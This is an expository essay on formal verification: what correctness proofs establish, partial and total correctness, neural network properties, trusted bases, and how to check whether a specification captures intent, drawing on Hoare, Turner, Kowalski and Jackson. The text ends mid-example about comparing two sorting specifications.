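# Do Verified Properties of an Implementation Establish the Intended Specification?

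## What does a correctness proof prove?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a circuit or a neural network meets a requirement written in a formal language. Testing checks a program only on the inputs the tester runs, whereas a proof covers every input the requirement applies to. Alan Turing presented a correctness argument for a small factorial program as early as 1949, at a conference in Cambridge, as Apt and Olderog (2019) recount in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*. Researchers have since verified compilers and the cores of operating systems, and more recently they have proved properties of neural networks.

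In formal methods, code is correct when it conforms to a specification, as the programming newsletter Computer Things explains in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025). This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which a program is incorrect when it does something its users didn't want. The newsletter gives the example of a function called `inc` whose only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer. The function computes x − 1, so it is provably correct, although anyone who reads its name expects x + 1.

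### Four objects and the links between them

To explain what went wrong with `inc`, it helps to distinguish three things that the word "program" conflates. The *intent* is what people want a system to do, before anyone writes it down formally. The *specification* is a formal statement used to judge whether an implementation is correct. On the philosopher Raymond Turner's account, a statement is a specification because it has this authority over an artefact. The *implementation* is the code or network meant to meet the specification.

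A correctness proof is about a mathematical object, so source code must first be represented as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes two common choices: a set of axioms and rules for what each program statement does, or a system of states with transitions between them. For a neural network, the usual choice is a function over real numbers. In each case, the object is called the *verification model*. The *deployed system* is the implementation as it runs, including its compiler, hardware, arithmetic and environment.

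| Link | What has to be true | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to specification | The formal statement allows the behaviour people wanted and excludes the rest | Review, worked examples, trial use |
| Specification to verification model | The model satisfies the statement | The correctness proof |
| Verification model to deployed system | The running system behaves as the model predicts, in every respect that matters to the statement | Further proofs, tests, inspection of hardware and tools |

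A correctness proof covers the link between specification and model. Turing distinguished two kinds of error, which can occur on either side of that link. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, an "error of functioning" occurs when a machine fails to execute its instructions properly. An "error of conclusion" occurs when the abstract machine works correctly but does not accomplish its task, for instance because the program meets a specification that misstates the users' requirements.

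### A small proof in full

Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the standard notation for requirements on programs. Authors now write it as {P} S {Q}, a *Hoare triple*. S is a program, the *precondition* P is an assertion about the variables before S starts, and the *postcondition* Q is an assertion about them when S finishes. The triple means that if P is true at the start, Q will be true on completion.

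Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. All variables are nonnegative integers.

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

With x = 7 and y = 2, r runs through 7, 5, 3 and 1 while q counts from 0 to 3. The loop then stops, because 2 is larger than 1. Hoare proved this triple, where DIV stands for the program:

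{ true } DIV { x = r + y·q and r < y }

The precondition "true" puts no restriction on the inputs. The proof relies on the equation x = r + y·q, which is a *loop invariant*, an assertion that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. It holds before the loop because r starts as x and q starts as 0. Each pass replaces r with r − y and q with 1 + q, so the right-hand side becomes (r − y) + y·(1 + q), which equals r + y·q. When the loop ends, the equation still holds and the loop condition y ≤ r is false, so r is less than y. This proves both halves of the postcondition for every x and y without running the program.

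"Every x and y" includes y = 0, which looks wrong, since division by zero has no answer. In that case the loop subtracts zero from r for ever. The triple is true all the same, because it concerns only runs that finish. Apt and Olderog give the two definitions that separate these matters:

- *Partial correctness*: every terminating run of S that starts in a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying Q.
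- *Total correctness*: every run of S that starts in a state satisfying P terminates, and ends in a state satisfying Q.

A program is partially correct if any answer it gives is right, and totally correct if it also always terminates. Proving total correctness for DIV requires assuming y > 0 at the start and finding a quantity, such as r, that decreases on every pass through the loop and cannot fall below zero. A program that loops forever on all inputs is partially correct for every postcondition, and Hoare called his triple a necessary but not sufficient condition for the program's correctness.

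Even this proof has a verification model that differs from a computer, because the integers of mathematics are infinite and a machine can represent only finitely many. So Hoare chose nine axioms of arithmetic that hold both for the infinite integers and for a machine's finite set of nonnegative ones, whether the machine stops the program on overflow, stays at the largest number or wraps around to zero. His proof therefore holds on all of these machines, but a proof that also assumed there is no largest integer might not hold on any of them.

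### Safety properties

Partial correctness is a *safety property*, a requirement that nothing of a specified bad kind ever happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the final state if the run stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs are in the set. Under the paper's exact definition of safety, every run that violates the property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property, so a violation always shows up at an identifiable point.

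For partial correctness, the bad thing is stopping in a state where the postcondition is false. However long a program has been running, it might still stop at the next step, so no finite part of a run can show that the program never terminates. Alpern and Schneider therefore class termination as a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. They prove that every property, in their sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, total correctness is partial correctness together with termination.

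A safety property rules out a stated kind of event, whether or not that event is harmful. For example, serving requests in the order they arrive is a safety property. Proving a safety property of a robot might show only that it never moves above a speed limit, which is also true of a robot that never moves.

### Properties of neural networks

Turing could compare his program with the mathematical definition of a factorial. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, regards the same ambition as unrealistic for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture. Researchers instead verify particular things they want of a network's behaviour. These usually have the form "for any input of this kind, the network produces an output of that kind". If f is the function that the network computes, D a region of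 inputs and P a region of outputs, the property is:

for every x in D, f(x) lies in P

This is a Hoare triple with precondition D and postcondition P. Partial and total correctness are equivalent here because Albarghouthi models a network as a loop-free graph of operations, which always yields an output.

One of his examples, from earlier work by Katz and colleagues, is a network that steers an aircraft away from others. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the system takes the one with the lowest score. D contains the situations in which a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet from a fast-moving aircraft, and P requires the score for doing nothing to be below 1,500. The property fits the idea that a distant aircraft is no cause for alarm, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft stays on course, since another manoeuvre could score even lower.

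The property that researchers have studied most is *local robustness*: a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. For a given input c and a distance ε,

for every x with ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(c))

Here ‖x − c‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, and class gives the label with the highest output. D is the set of inputs close to c, and P is the set of outputs whose top label is the one the network gives to c. Albarghouthi takes a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with each pixel between 0 and 1, and sets ε to 0.1.

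He introduces the example as the requirement that a change in brightness should not change the label. The formula is stricter than that in one way, because it also covers changes that brighten some pixels and darken others. It is laxer in another, because it doesn't cover a picture brightened by 0.2. It also compares the label at x only with the label at c, so a network that classifies this 7 as a 1 can still satisfy it.

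### What a verifier guarantees, and what it takes on trust

A verifier, whether a set of proof rules or an automatic tool, is *sound* if every property it certifies is true of the verification model. It is *complete* if it can certify every property that is true of the model. Hoare's rules are sound for partial correctness, but they are not complete on their own. Apt and Olderog point out that the rules alone cannot even show that x differs from 1 after the assignment x := 0, because they cannot derive the arithmetical fact that 0 differs from 1. Adding axioms of arithmetic does not solve this in general, since no mechanical proof system can prove all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. The computer scientist Stephen Cook therefore proved that Hoare's rules can prove every true triple about programs of this simple kind, provided that all true assertions can be assumed without proof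 and the language is expressive enough to state the intermediate steps.

Complete network verifiers turn the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it, which yields either a proof or a *counterexample*, an input in D whose output lies outside P. Approximate verifiers push the whole region D through the network at once, tracking a simple shape that encloses all the values each node can take. Suppose a network copies its input x, which lies between 0 and 1, to two nodes and subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but a method that tracks only a range for each node must allow for any output from −1 to 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. The method is sound but incomplete, so its failure to find a proof is no evidence that the property is false.

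Soundness is the property that matters to anyone relying on a certificate, but it holds only with respect to the mathematical model used in the proof. For example, a proof about a network over the real numbers does not by itself cover the floating-point arithmetic that computers use, which rounds results.

Every proof also has a *trusted base*, the tools, code and hardware that it relies on but does not verify. One example is the trusted base of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls programs' access to memory and to one another). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the hardware, and the software that checks the proofs. The compiler is no longer on the list for some types of processor, because an automatic tool now verifies the compiled code. A proof also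 has *environment assumptions* about inputs, users, hardware and the physical world. The seL4 proofs assume, for example, that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than fifteen years of testing and use since it completed that proof in 2009. In the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the places where the proof relied on assumptions about hardware and compilers. These are the project's own figures, and they count departures from the specification, not errors in the specification itself. Still, if the proof is sound, one would expect defects to appear outside what the proof covered, as these did.

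### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification is the right one. The seL4 developers do both. They still test code they have already proved correct, which they describe as "testing the specification." These tests show whether the kernel's interface behaves as its designers intended.

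Leftpad is a function that adds characters to the left of a piece of text until it reaches a given width. Programmers have contributed machine-checked proofs of it in many languages to a public collection. As Computer Things explains, they proved that the length of the result is the larger of the requested width and the original length. But people use leftpad to make text line up on the screen, and text of the right length may not line up when several units of stored text appear as one visible character. One of the verified versions puts too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter that carries several marks, even though its proof is valid. Length was a stand-in for appearance, which is much harder to specify. The core Unicode standard runs to 1,243 pages, and whether two lines look aligned may depend on the font.

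In 1969, Hoare wrote that his techniques could prove that a program accomplishes its user's intentions if someone can describe those intentions rigorously as assertions about the program's variables, and if the implementation of the programming language obeys the axioms used in the proof. If the compiler and the hardware were also proved correct, he expected that only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results. The proof of the program establishes none of these conditions, so one needs further facts to conclude that a proved program does what was intended.

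## Is defining a relation the same as implementing it?

Hoare's postcondition for division is x = r + y·q and r < y. It is true when x is 7, y is 2, r is 1 and q is 3, whether or not anyone has written a program that finds those numbers. A formula like this defines a *relation*, the set of combinations of values that make it true. A program also determines a relation, because every run that finishes pairs inputs with outputs. A correctness proof for a program of this kind compares the two relations.

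### One formula, three uses

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, works through the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. With z | x for "z divides x", his definition amounts to:

Gcd(x, y, z) holds exactly when z | x and z | y, and w ≤ z for every w such that w | x and w | y

In words, z divides x, z divides y, and every number w that divides both is at most z. The common divisors of 12 and 18 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so Gcd(12, 18, 6) is true and Gcd(12, 18, 3) is false. The formula contains no method for finding the 6. Turner sets beside it a version of Euclid's algorithm, in which x mod y is the remainder when y divides x:

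```
read x, y;
r := x mod y;
while r ≠ 0 do
    x := y;  y := r;  r := x mod y;
write y
```

For 12 and 18, r takes the values 12, 6 and 0, and the program writes 6 without listing divisors or looking for the largest. This works because r is x minus a multiple of y, so any number that divides x and y also divides r, and any number that divides y and r also divides x. Each pass therefore leaves the common divisors unchanged. When r reaches 0, y divides x, so y is the largest number that divides both.

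Turner writes P(x, y, z) to mean that the program, given x and y, outputs z. The program is correct if its outputs agree with the definition:

for all x, y and z, P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z)

This condition compares the two relations, but it doesn't establish that the program should be judged against the formula. In Turner's view, the formula alone is a definition of how three numbers are related. It becomes a specification only when someone makes it the standard for whether a program is correct.

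The same formula can also serve as a theory. Turner imagines someone finding Euclid's program on a piece of paper, written in an unfamiliar programming language. The finder runs it on various inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. If the program's last line said "write x", it would answer 12 instead of 6 for the inputs 12 and 18. Faced with this mismatch, someone who had adopted Gcd as a specification would keep the formula and correct the program, while the finder would keep the program and look for a better formula.

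Turner thinks specifications often begin as theories. Analysts interview clients, form a hypothesis about what the clients want and revise it until everyone agrees. The description gains authority over the software only then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turner regards this as an idealisation. People also revise specifications, for instance when a system would cost too much to build or when the formal statement misrepresents what the clients wanted. So a failed proof shows that a program doesn't match a formula, and people still have to decide which one is wrong.

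### "What" and "how"

People often say that a specification describes what a program should do and the code describes how. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, a commentary on a book by Turner, points out that this distinction assumes the "how" correctly implements the "what". A program meant to compute a function f may instead compute another function g. It still expresses an algorithm perfectly well, and Rapaport adds that it may be difficult, perhaps even logically impossible, to determine which function it was supposed to compute.

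Rapaport gives an example from his own teaching. Before he had ever used a spreadsheet, an assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells, then type an equals sign in a third and click on the first two. He followed the instructions correctly without realising that he was adding. He concludes that programs need not have purposes, which he takes Turner to deny. The disagreement matters less for verification than it seems, because on either view the standard of correctness must come from outside the instructions.

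Northeastern University's course notes *Implementations as Formal Specifications* call it "a really bad idea" to try to avoid this by letting the program be its own specification. The program would be correct by definition, however badly it served its purpose, and every accidental feature would become a requirement.

### Programs that satisfy the condition without answering

Turner's condition requires only partial correctness, so a program that never answers satisfies it.

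Inputs of zero cause further problems. Every number divides 0, so the common divisors of 0 and 0 have no largest member, and no z makes Gcd(0, 0, z) true. A program can therefore satisfy the condition on that input only by giving no answer. The inputs 12 and 0 do have a greatest common divisor, 12, but the program's first step is to compute 12 mod 0, which is a division by zero.

Whether the program still satisfies the condition depends on what the programming language does next:

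- If the run stops with an error and no output, the condition holds, although the user gets no answer.
- If the language defines x mod 0 as 0, the program writes 0, which is wrong because 0 does not divide 12.
- If the language defines x mod 0 as x, the program writes 12, which is right. But it also writes 0 for the inputs 0 and 0, where every answer is wrong.

So the program is correct for all inputs, in Turner's sense, only in the one of these three languages where it crashes. A more useful requirement is that the program produces an answer whenever the inputs have a greatest common divisor, and that every answer satisfies Gcd. In a language that stops with an error, Turner's program fails the first part of this requirement for inputs such as 12 and 0. Adding a line that writes x when y is 0 and x is nonzero would fix this.

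Black raises the same problem in his Design Automation Conference paper *Is 'Implementation Implies Specification' Enough?* (2000). Engineers typically check an implementation by proving that it implies its specification. This ensures that the implementation has only allowed behaviours but, as Black observes, not that it has any behaviour at all. He proposes correctness statements with a safety part, which keeps the usual implication, and a liveness part.

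The extreme case is a contradictory model of a system, whose formulas cannot all be true together. No behaviour fits them, so they imply every specification. In *Simple contradiction proof* (2022), an exchange with malkovick on the mailing list for TLA+, a language for describing systems, Merz warns that even elaborate theorems are meaningless if the description does not represent the actual system, and advises users to be "suspicious of success".

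### When do proved properties add up to a specification?

Proofs often cover a few properties that the right answer has, instead of a full definition of the right answer. To see what such proofs establish together, treat each property φ as a relation, the set of input-output pairs it allows. An implementation P satisfies φ if every pair it produces lies in φ, which is written P ⊆ φ. Let S be the specification that matters, and suppose that all anyone knows about P is that it satisfies φ1, …, φn. This knowledge guarantees that P satisfies S exactly when

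φ1 ∩ … ∩ φn ⊆ S

that is, when every pair that all the properties allow is also a pair that S allows.

If the inclusion holds, then every input-output pair that P produces lies in all the properties, so it lies in S. If the inclusion fails, there is an input a and an output b that all the properties allow and S forbids. A program that returns b on input a and loops forever on every other input satisfies all the properties but violates S. Nothing known about P rules out that P is this program.

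The same problem arises even if we also know that P always returns an answer, which rules out programs that hardly ever do. If we take any program that always returns an answer and satisfies the properties, and change its answer on input a to b, the altered program still always returns an answer and satisfies every property, but it violates S.

Suppose the inputs are positive and the proved properties are that the output divides both inputs and is positive. A program that always returns 1 satisfies both. For 12 and 18, the two properties allow 1, 2, 3 and 6, while Gcd allows only 6. Also proving that the output never exceeds either input would make no difference, since 1 satisfies that too. The missing property is that every common divisor is at most the output, and proving it would leave 6 as the only answer.

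A passed test is a property of the same kind, for example "if the inputs are 12 and 18, the output is 6". A program that returns 6 for this pair and 1 for all others passes the test and has the other properties as well. A similar program can pass any finite list of tests and still be wrong on other inputs. The number of properties is therefore a poor guide to how much they establish. A single property that excludes every wrong answer establishes more than a hundred that all allow the same wrong one.

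One also cannot tell from the properties alone whether something is missing, because that depends on the task. Kowalski's *The relation between logic programming and logic specification* (1984) gives the example of sorting, where the output must be in order and must be a rearrangement of the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first requirement. Kowalski points out that a definition of orderedness is a complete specification for testing or generating ordered sequences, but only a partial one for sorting.

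Northeastern University's *Lecture 7* calls a specification *sound* if every implementation it admits is correct, and *complete* if it admits every correct implementation. (Earlier, these words described verifiers; here they describe the specification itself.) For positive inputs, the specification "positive and divides both" is complete but not sound. A specification that is too weak may still be worth proving, since a violation reveals a bug. But as Goldberg (2020) explains in *On Verifying Designs With Incomplete Specification*, an implementation can meet such a specification and still have unwanted properties or lack desired ones.

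Whether the properties imply S is a mathematical question only if someone has formalised S. Nobody can prove that the properties imply what people want but have never formalised.

### From the specification to the program, and back

If a property φ holds of every input-output pair that the specification S allows, and the program P satisfies S, then φ holds of every pair P produces. A theorem about greatest common divisors therefore applies to any correct program that computes them. For example, the greatest common divisor of x and y always divides x + y, so the output of such a program also divides x + y, and we can conclude this without examining the code again.

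Reasoning in the opposite direction is unsafe. The output divides both inputs in every pair that Gcd allows and in every pair that the always-1 program produces, but this does not make the program correct. Even a correct program can have properties that its specification doesn't require.

On a map where A connects to D through either B or C, and all roads are the same length, A–B–D and A–C–D both satisfy the specification "return some shortest path". A program that tries neighbours in alphabetical order is correct, and has the property that its route from A to D always passes through B. An equally correct replacement may go through C, and would then bypass the depot of a delivery firm that had chosen B because of the old program's behaviour.

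Northeastern's lecture has a smaller example, a function that returns the longest string in a list. Given "a", "bb" and "cc", one version returns "cc" and another returns "bb". A specification that required the first of the longest strings would reject the version that returns "cc", even though users have no reason to complain about it.

Properties carry over both ways when S allows exactly one output for each input, and P satisfies S and always answers. P's answer to each input must then be the one S allows, so P and S contain exactly the same pairs, and any property of those pairs holds for both.

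Gcd meets the one-output condition for positive inputs. If z and z′ were both greatest common divisors of x and y, each would be at most the other, so they would be equal. All correct programs that always return a result therefore return the same one, whether they use Euclid's method or try every candidate. Their running time and memory use may differ, because the relation does not specify them. The requirement to always return a result is needed here too. A correct program that returns a result only when y is 1 always returns 1, but greatest common divisors are not always 1.

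These comparisons suit programs that read an input, write an output and stop. For a system that runs indefinitely, such as an operating system, verifiers compare whole runs using a relation called refinement.

### Relations that no program decides

Some relations are clearly defined and have exactly one output for each input, but no program can compute them. The best-known example is halting. Let Halts(p, x, b) mean that b is "yes" if program p eventually stops on input x, and "no" if it runs forever. Every program either stops on a given input or doesn't, so exactly one value of b is correct for each p and x.

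Suppose some program h could always correctly determine whether a program stops on a given input. We could then write a program d that takes a program p, uses h to check whether p stops when given its own text as input, then loops forever if h outputs "yes" and stops if h outputs "no". When d runs on its own text, it stops if h outputs "no" and runs forever if h outputs "yes". Either way h is wrong, so no such program can exist.

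However, the impossibility concerns a program that always answers. A program can easily satisfy the specification without deciding it, by running p on x and writing "yes" if p stops. Every answer it gives is right, so it satisfies the analogue of Turner's condition, but it never writes "no". A user who has waited an hour cannot tell whether p runs forever or needs another minute.

Verification has the same problem. Queen's University's *Unimplementable specifications* (2021), another set of course notes, lists "Does a program satisfy a given specification?" among the semantic problems, which concern what a program means rather than how it is written. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any nontrivial semantic problem for all programs, where "nontrivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. People can still prove a particular program correct, as Hoare did,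 but no tool can return the right verdict for every program.

### Can a specification run?

Kowalski's paper contains the strongest case against a sharp line between defining and implementing. In *logic programming*, programmers write rules of the form "A if B and C", which a computer can treat as the procedure "to do A, do B and do C". His specification of sorting is such a rule:

Sort(x, y) if Permutation(x, y) and Ordered(y)

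Read as a statement, Kowalski's sorting rule means that y is a sorted version of x if y is a rearrangement of x and is in order. Read as a procedure, it means generating rearrangements of x until one is in order. This works but can be slow, because a list of ten different items has 3,628,800 rearrangements. Kowalski also gives a much faster program, also made up of logical rules, that repeatedly swaps pairs of items that are out of order. He concludes that a complete specification and a program differ only in efficiency.

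In this setting a program is a set of rules from which a theorem prover derives input-output pairs. If the specification logically implies every rule, the program can derive only pairs that also follow from the specification, so it is partially correct. Kowalski admits that this direction of implication may seem counter-intuitive. A program with no rules is partially correct, because there is nothing for the specification to imply. He therefore adds a second condition, completeness, which requires the program to derive every pair that follows from the specification. This rules out the empty program, but it is too strong for a task such as finding some shortest path, because the program would have to be able to produce all of them.

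In the published discussion of the paper, Donald Sannella objected that some specifications lead to programs that never terminate. The definition of the greatest common divisor, for example, requires checking every number that might divide both inputs, and a computer needs a stopping point. Kowalski replied that if the definition implies that a greatest common divisor exists for the given numbers, a complete theorem prover is guaranteed to find a proof, and most provers would construct the number along the way. That guarantee covers 12 and 18 but not 0 and 0, which have no greatest common divisor under this definition, so the prover may search forever.

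Kowalski's general claim, that all relations defined by complete specifications are executable, also depends on what he means by "define". For him, a set of sentences defines a relation if the relation contains exactly the pairs that can be proved from those sentences. He acknowledges that this conflicts with the usual meaning, under which simple sentences can define relations that no program computes, such as halting. A theorem prover can confirm every case in which a program stops, but no finite set of axioms proves exactly the true statements that programs run forever. Kowalski's claim is right for relations whose members a machine can list, but it doesn't show that every definition in the ordinary sense is a slow program.

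Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against restricting specification languages to what a machine can execute. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarises their arguments before replying to them. On his account, they argue that executability limits what a language can express, and that proving a general property of a specification is more powerful than running individual cases. An executable specification may produce one particular result when several would be acceptable, and it may tempt programmers to copy its structure. They also argue that an implementation is easier to verify against an abstract specification than against an executable one that organises its data differently.

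Fuchs responded by making their examples executable. For the greatest common divisor of I and J, he kept the definition but limited the search to numbers up to I, reasoning that no integer has a divisor larger than itself. That is true of every positive integer, but not of 0. If the natural numbers include 0, his specification finds no answer for the inputs 0 and 5, although 5 divides both. The original formula doesn't have this flaw, so in this case making it executable also changed what it accepts.

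Hayes and Jones doubted that a suitable limit would always be easy to find. Fuchs conceded this and suggested that an educated guess at the limit can always force the search to end. That is true, but a limit that is too low can exclude the right answer.

He has a better reply to the objection that execution forces a single result. Logic languages work with relations, so they can return several answers. When he sorts three records, two of which have the same key, his specification returns both acceptable orders. Whether execution narrows a specification therefore depends on the language, and the objection would apply more strongly to a specification written as an ordinary step-by-step program.

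A similar dispute has arisen over the documents that developers write for AI coding agents. The blog Haskell for all argues that a specification precise enough to reliably generate a working implementation must become code or something close to it. Turner's formula shows that precision alone does not require this, since it defines the right answer for every pair of positive numbers without giving any steps of the calculation. A programmer, theorem prover or coding agent still has to supply the steps.

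Fuchs wanted specifications to be executable mainly so that users could validate them. Users who cannot read a formula can watch what it does when it runs and object. Gravell and Henderson's *Executing formal specifications need not be harmful* (1996) reports a case study that used execution to validate the published specification of a commercial software package. Even Hayes and Jones conceded that it is hard to relate a specification to people's requirements, though they wanted other solutions.

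Kowalski remarked that one cannot get a specification right the first time. In the discussion of his paper, Meir Lehman, a colleague at Imperial College, replied that one cannot get it right at all, because writing a specification and running the program change people's view of the problem. Kowalski largely agreed. He thought it more important that people can easily change a specification, and that running it early shows them where they need to.

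## How can one tell whether a specification says what was meant?

A proof relates formal statements to one another, but what people want is not a formal statement until someone writes it as one. Suppose the buyers of a sorting program express their wishes as a formula I, and a prover shows that every program satisfying the specification S also satisfies I. The proof does not show that I captures the buyers' wishes, so they now have the same question about I that they had about S.

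People can still gather evidence. They can work out what a specification commits them to and see whether they want it.

### The machine and the world around it

Much of what people want from software happens outside the computer. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the *machine*, the computer with its software, from the *environment*, the part of the world that the machine interacts with. A customer's *requirement*, R, is a condition on the environment, for example that a lift comes when someone presses the button. Jackson worked out these ideas with Pamela Zave, who writes that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

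A lift controller cannot move the car directly. It can switch the motor on and off and read the sensors in the shaft, and these are the events and states that the machine and the environment share. Jackson therefore restricts the specification S to shared events and states, so that programmers can meet it without knowing anything else about the building. The environment assumptions, W, connect switching a motor to moving a lift. They are statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Together they must satisfy

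W, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's lift is simple enough to calculate. Among his assumptions are these:

- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor stops while it is raising the car, the car rises a further 8 inches and halts.

The controller switches the motor off when the sensor comes on. A rising car trips the sensor 8.25 inches below the floor, coasts for 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If R requires the car to stop within half an inch of the floor, W and S entail R.

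Now suppose the brake wears until the car coasts for 14 inches. The controller still switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, so S holds, and any proof that the software satisfies S remains valid. But the car stops 5.75 inches above the floor, so R is false. R still follows from W and S, but W is no longer true, which one could discover by measuring the lift but not by studying the code.

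W has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and Jackson warns that new systems can change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are hard to predict. Attempting the deduction can also show that software alone cannot meet a requirement. One of Jackson's imaginary customers wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no controller could do this without new sensors.

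### What the terms refer to

The formulas for W and R contain terms such as "car" and "floor", which someone has to connect to things in the world. Jackson does this with a *designation*, an informal rule for recognising what a formal term refers to. If Mother(x, y) is designated as "x is the mother of y", readers cannot tell whether it includes stepmothers and adoptive mothers. "x is the genetic mother of y" is clearer.

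A definition introduces a term as shorthand for others and adds no information about the world. In Jackson's warehouse example, the expected stock is defined as all the items received minus all the items issued. The actual stock needs its own designation, the number of items in the building. Stating that the two are always equal assumes, among other things, that nobody steals anything. If a team defined "stock" as items received minus items issued, it could prove many theorems about stock, but all of them would still hold if thieves had emptied the warehouse.

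Jackson traces part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a confusion of this kind. A control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The panel was supposed to show "shut" exactly when the valve was shut, but the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve. An explicit designation would have made it plain that the current was only a stand-in for the valve's position, although it would not have measured that position.

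Even a carefully written designation may leave hard cases. It may be unclear, for example, whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether a flight counts as two if different planes fly its two legs. Jackson advises building on terms for things people can recognise reliably, such as take-offs and landings, and defining the other terms from them. Some error remains, and he concludes that no claim that the system will meet its requirements can be more accurate than the match between the formal terms and the world.

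### "Specification" has several meanings

Partridge and Galton (1995) argue in *The Specification of 'Specification'* that no single agreed meaning of "specification" stands up to scrutiny. They find various overlapping interpretations and complain that many practitioners and theorists wrongly assume the word already has a clear meaning.

The lift with the worn brake meets its specification in Jackson's sense, which covers only the motor and the sensors. A customer who used "specification" to mean R would say that the lift fails it. Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) uses the word for any collection of statements by which people judge whether a system is correct, so even a test can be a specification. According to the same article, people also use the word for an abstract model of a system. Anyone who hears that a system "meets its specification" therefore needs to ask what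 "specification" refers to.

### What a specification of sorting leaves open

Sorting avoids the problem of worn brakes, because the input and the output are both inside the computer. Even so, its specification needs both of the conditions in Kowalski's example. The output must be in order:

Ordered(out): out[i] ≤ out[j] for all positions i < j

It must also be a rearrangement of the input, which rules out the program that always returns an empty list:

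Rearranged(in, out): every value occurs in out exactly as often as it occurs in in

For lists of plain numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output for each input.

If a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order and be a rearrangement of the input, it may allow several outputs when the items are records. If a clerk sorts payments by date and two payments have the same date, either may come first. That may be fine, or the clerk may have already sorted the payments by customer and expect each day's payments to stay in that order. Programmers call a sort that preserves the existing order of equal items *stable*, and neither condition requires stability. Neither condition limits the running time either, so Kowalski's procedure of trying one rearrangement after another meets the specification.

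Some of the freedom a specification leaves to implementations is useful. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, use sorting to illustrate how abstract a specification should be: it should capture what sorting means while allowing both quick sort and merge sort. An omission from a specification may therefore be deliberate, so after one is found, someone still has to decide whether it was a mistake.

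### Checking the formula itself

Suppose a sorting specification is meant to apply only to lists without repeated items, but its precondition requires in[i] ≠ in[j] for all positions i and j, instead of only for different positions. When i and j are the same, an item must differ from itself, so only the empty list meets the precondition. Any program that handles the empty list correctly therefore satisfies the specification, whatever it does with other lists. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, in which a program meets a specification only because the specification's conditions never apply or the program does nothing.

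The simplest check is to ask a tool for an input that meets the precondition. Here the tool would return the empty list, and the author might not notice anything wrong. It is better to ask for an input with two items, since the tool would then report that none exists. Environment assumptions need the same check, because if W contains a contradiction, every R follows from it.

The always-empty program also satisfies Ordered vacuously, because it never outputs two items to compare. A real sorting program outputs many such pairs, so someone checking it for vacuous satisfaction would find nothing suspicious, even though Ordered on its own is just as weak. The check can expose an empty proof, but it doesn't show that the specification excludes bad programs.

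One can test a specification by choosing a fact that ought to follow from it and trying to prove that fact. For example, the output of a sort should be as long as the input. This follows from Ordered and Rearranged together, but trying to prove it from Ordered alone yields a counterexample in which the input is 3, 1 and the output is empty.

Another natural expectation is that sorting a list already in order leaves it unchanged. This can be proved for plain numbers, but it is false for payments because two payments with the same date may change places. The failed proof doesn't show whether the specification is too weak or the expectation too strict, but the clerk now knows there is a choice to make.

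This method finds a missing restriction only if someone thinks to ask about it, and it does not detect a specification that is too strict. If Ordered used < instead of ≤, no output would be acceptable for a list with repeated items, but everything that followed from the original specification would still follow.

### Examples and second opinions

A single example exposes the mistaken <. The correct output for 2, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 2, and the faulty formula rejects it. This check requires no sorting program, since the formula can be evaluated on an input and a proposed output. Testing incorrect outputs is just as useful. Ordered accepts every correct output, so only an incorrect one that it also accepts, such as the empty list for 3, 1, reveals its weakness.

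The choice of examples matters too. Computer Things gives a specification for Max, a function that finds the largest number in a set: if Max returns x for a set, then x belongs to the set and no member of the set is larger. Computer Things acknowledges that this is incomplete because it doesn't settle what to do with an empty set. But the formula, read literally, does cover that case. Nothing belongs to the empty set, so Max can satisfy the formula only by returning no value for it. A reader would notice this by trying the empty set as an example, but not by trying a dozen ordinary sets.

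People tend to test a specification on examples they already had in mind, but a second specification written by someone else can suggest others. Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, observes that if two different specifications both accept a program, the difference between them indicates a gap. A tool can look for such a difference by searching for an input and output that one specification accepts and the other rejects. Suppose two teams specify sorting, and both require the output to be in order. Team A also requires the output to contain the same set of values as the input, while Team B requires it to have the same length as the input.

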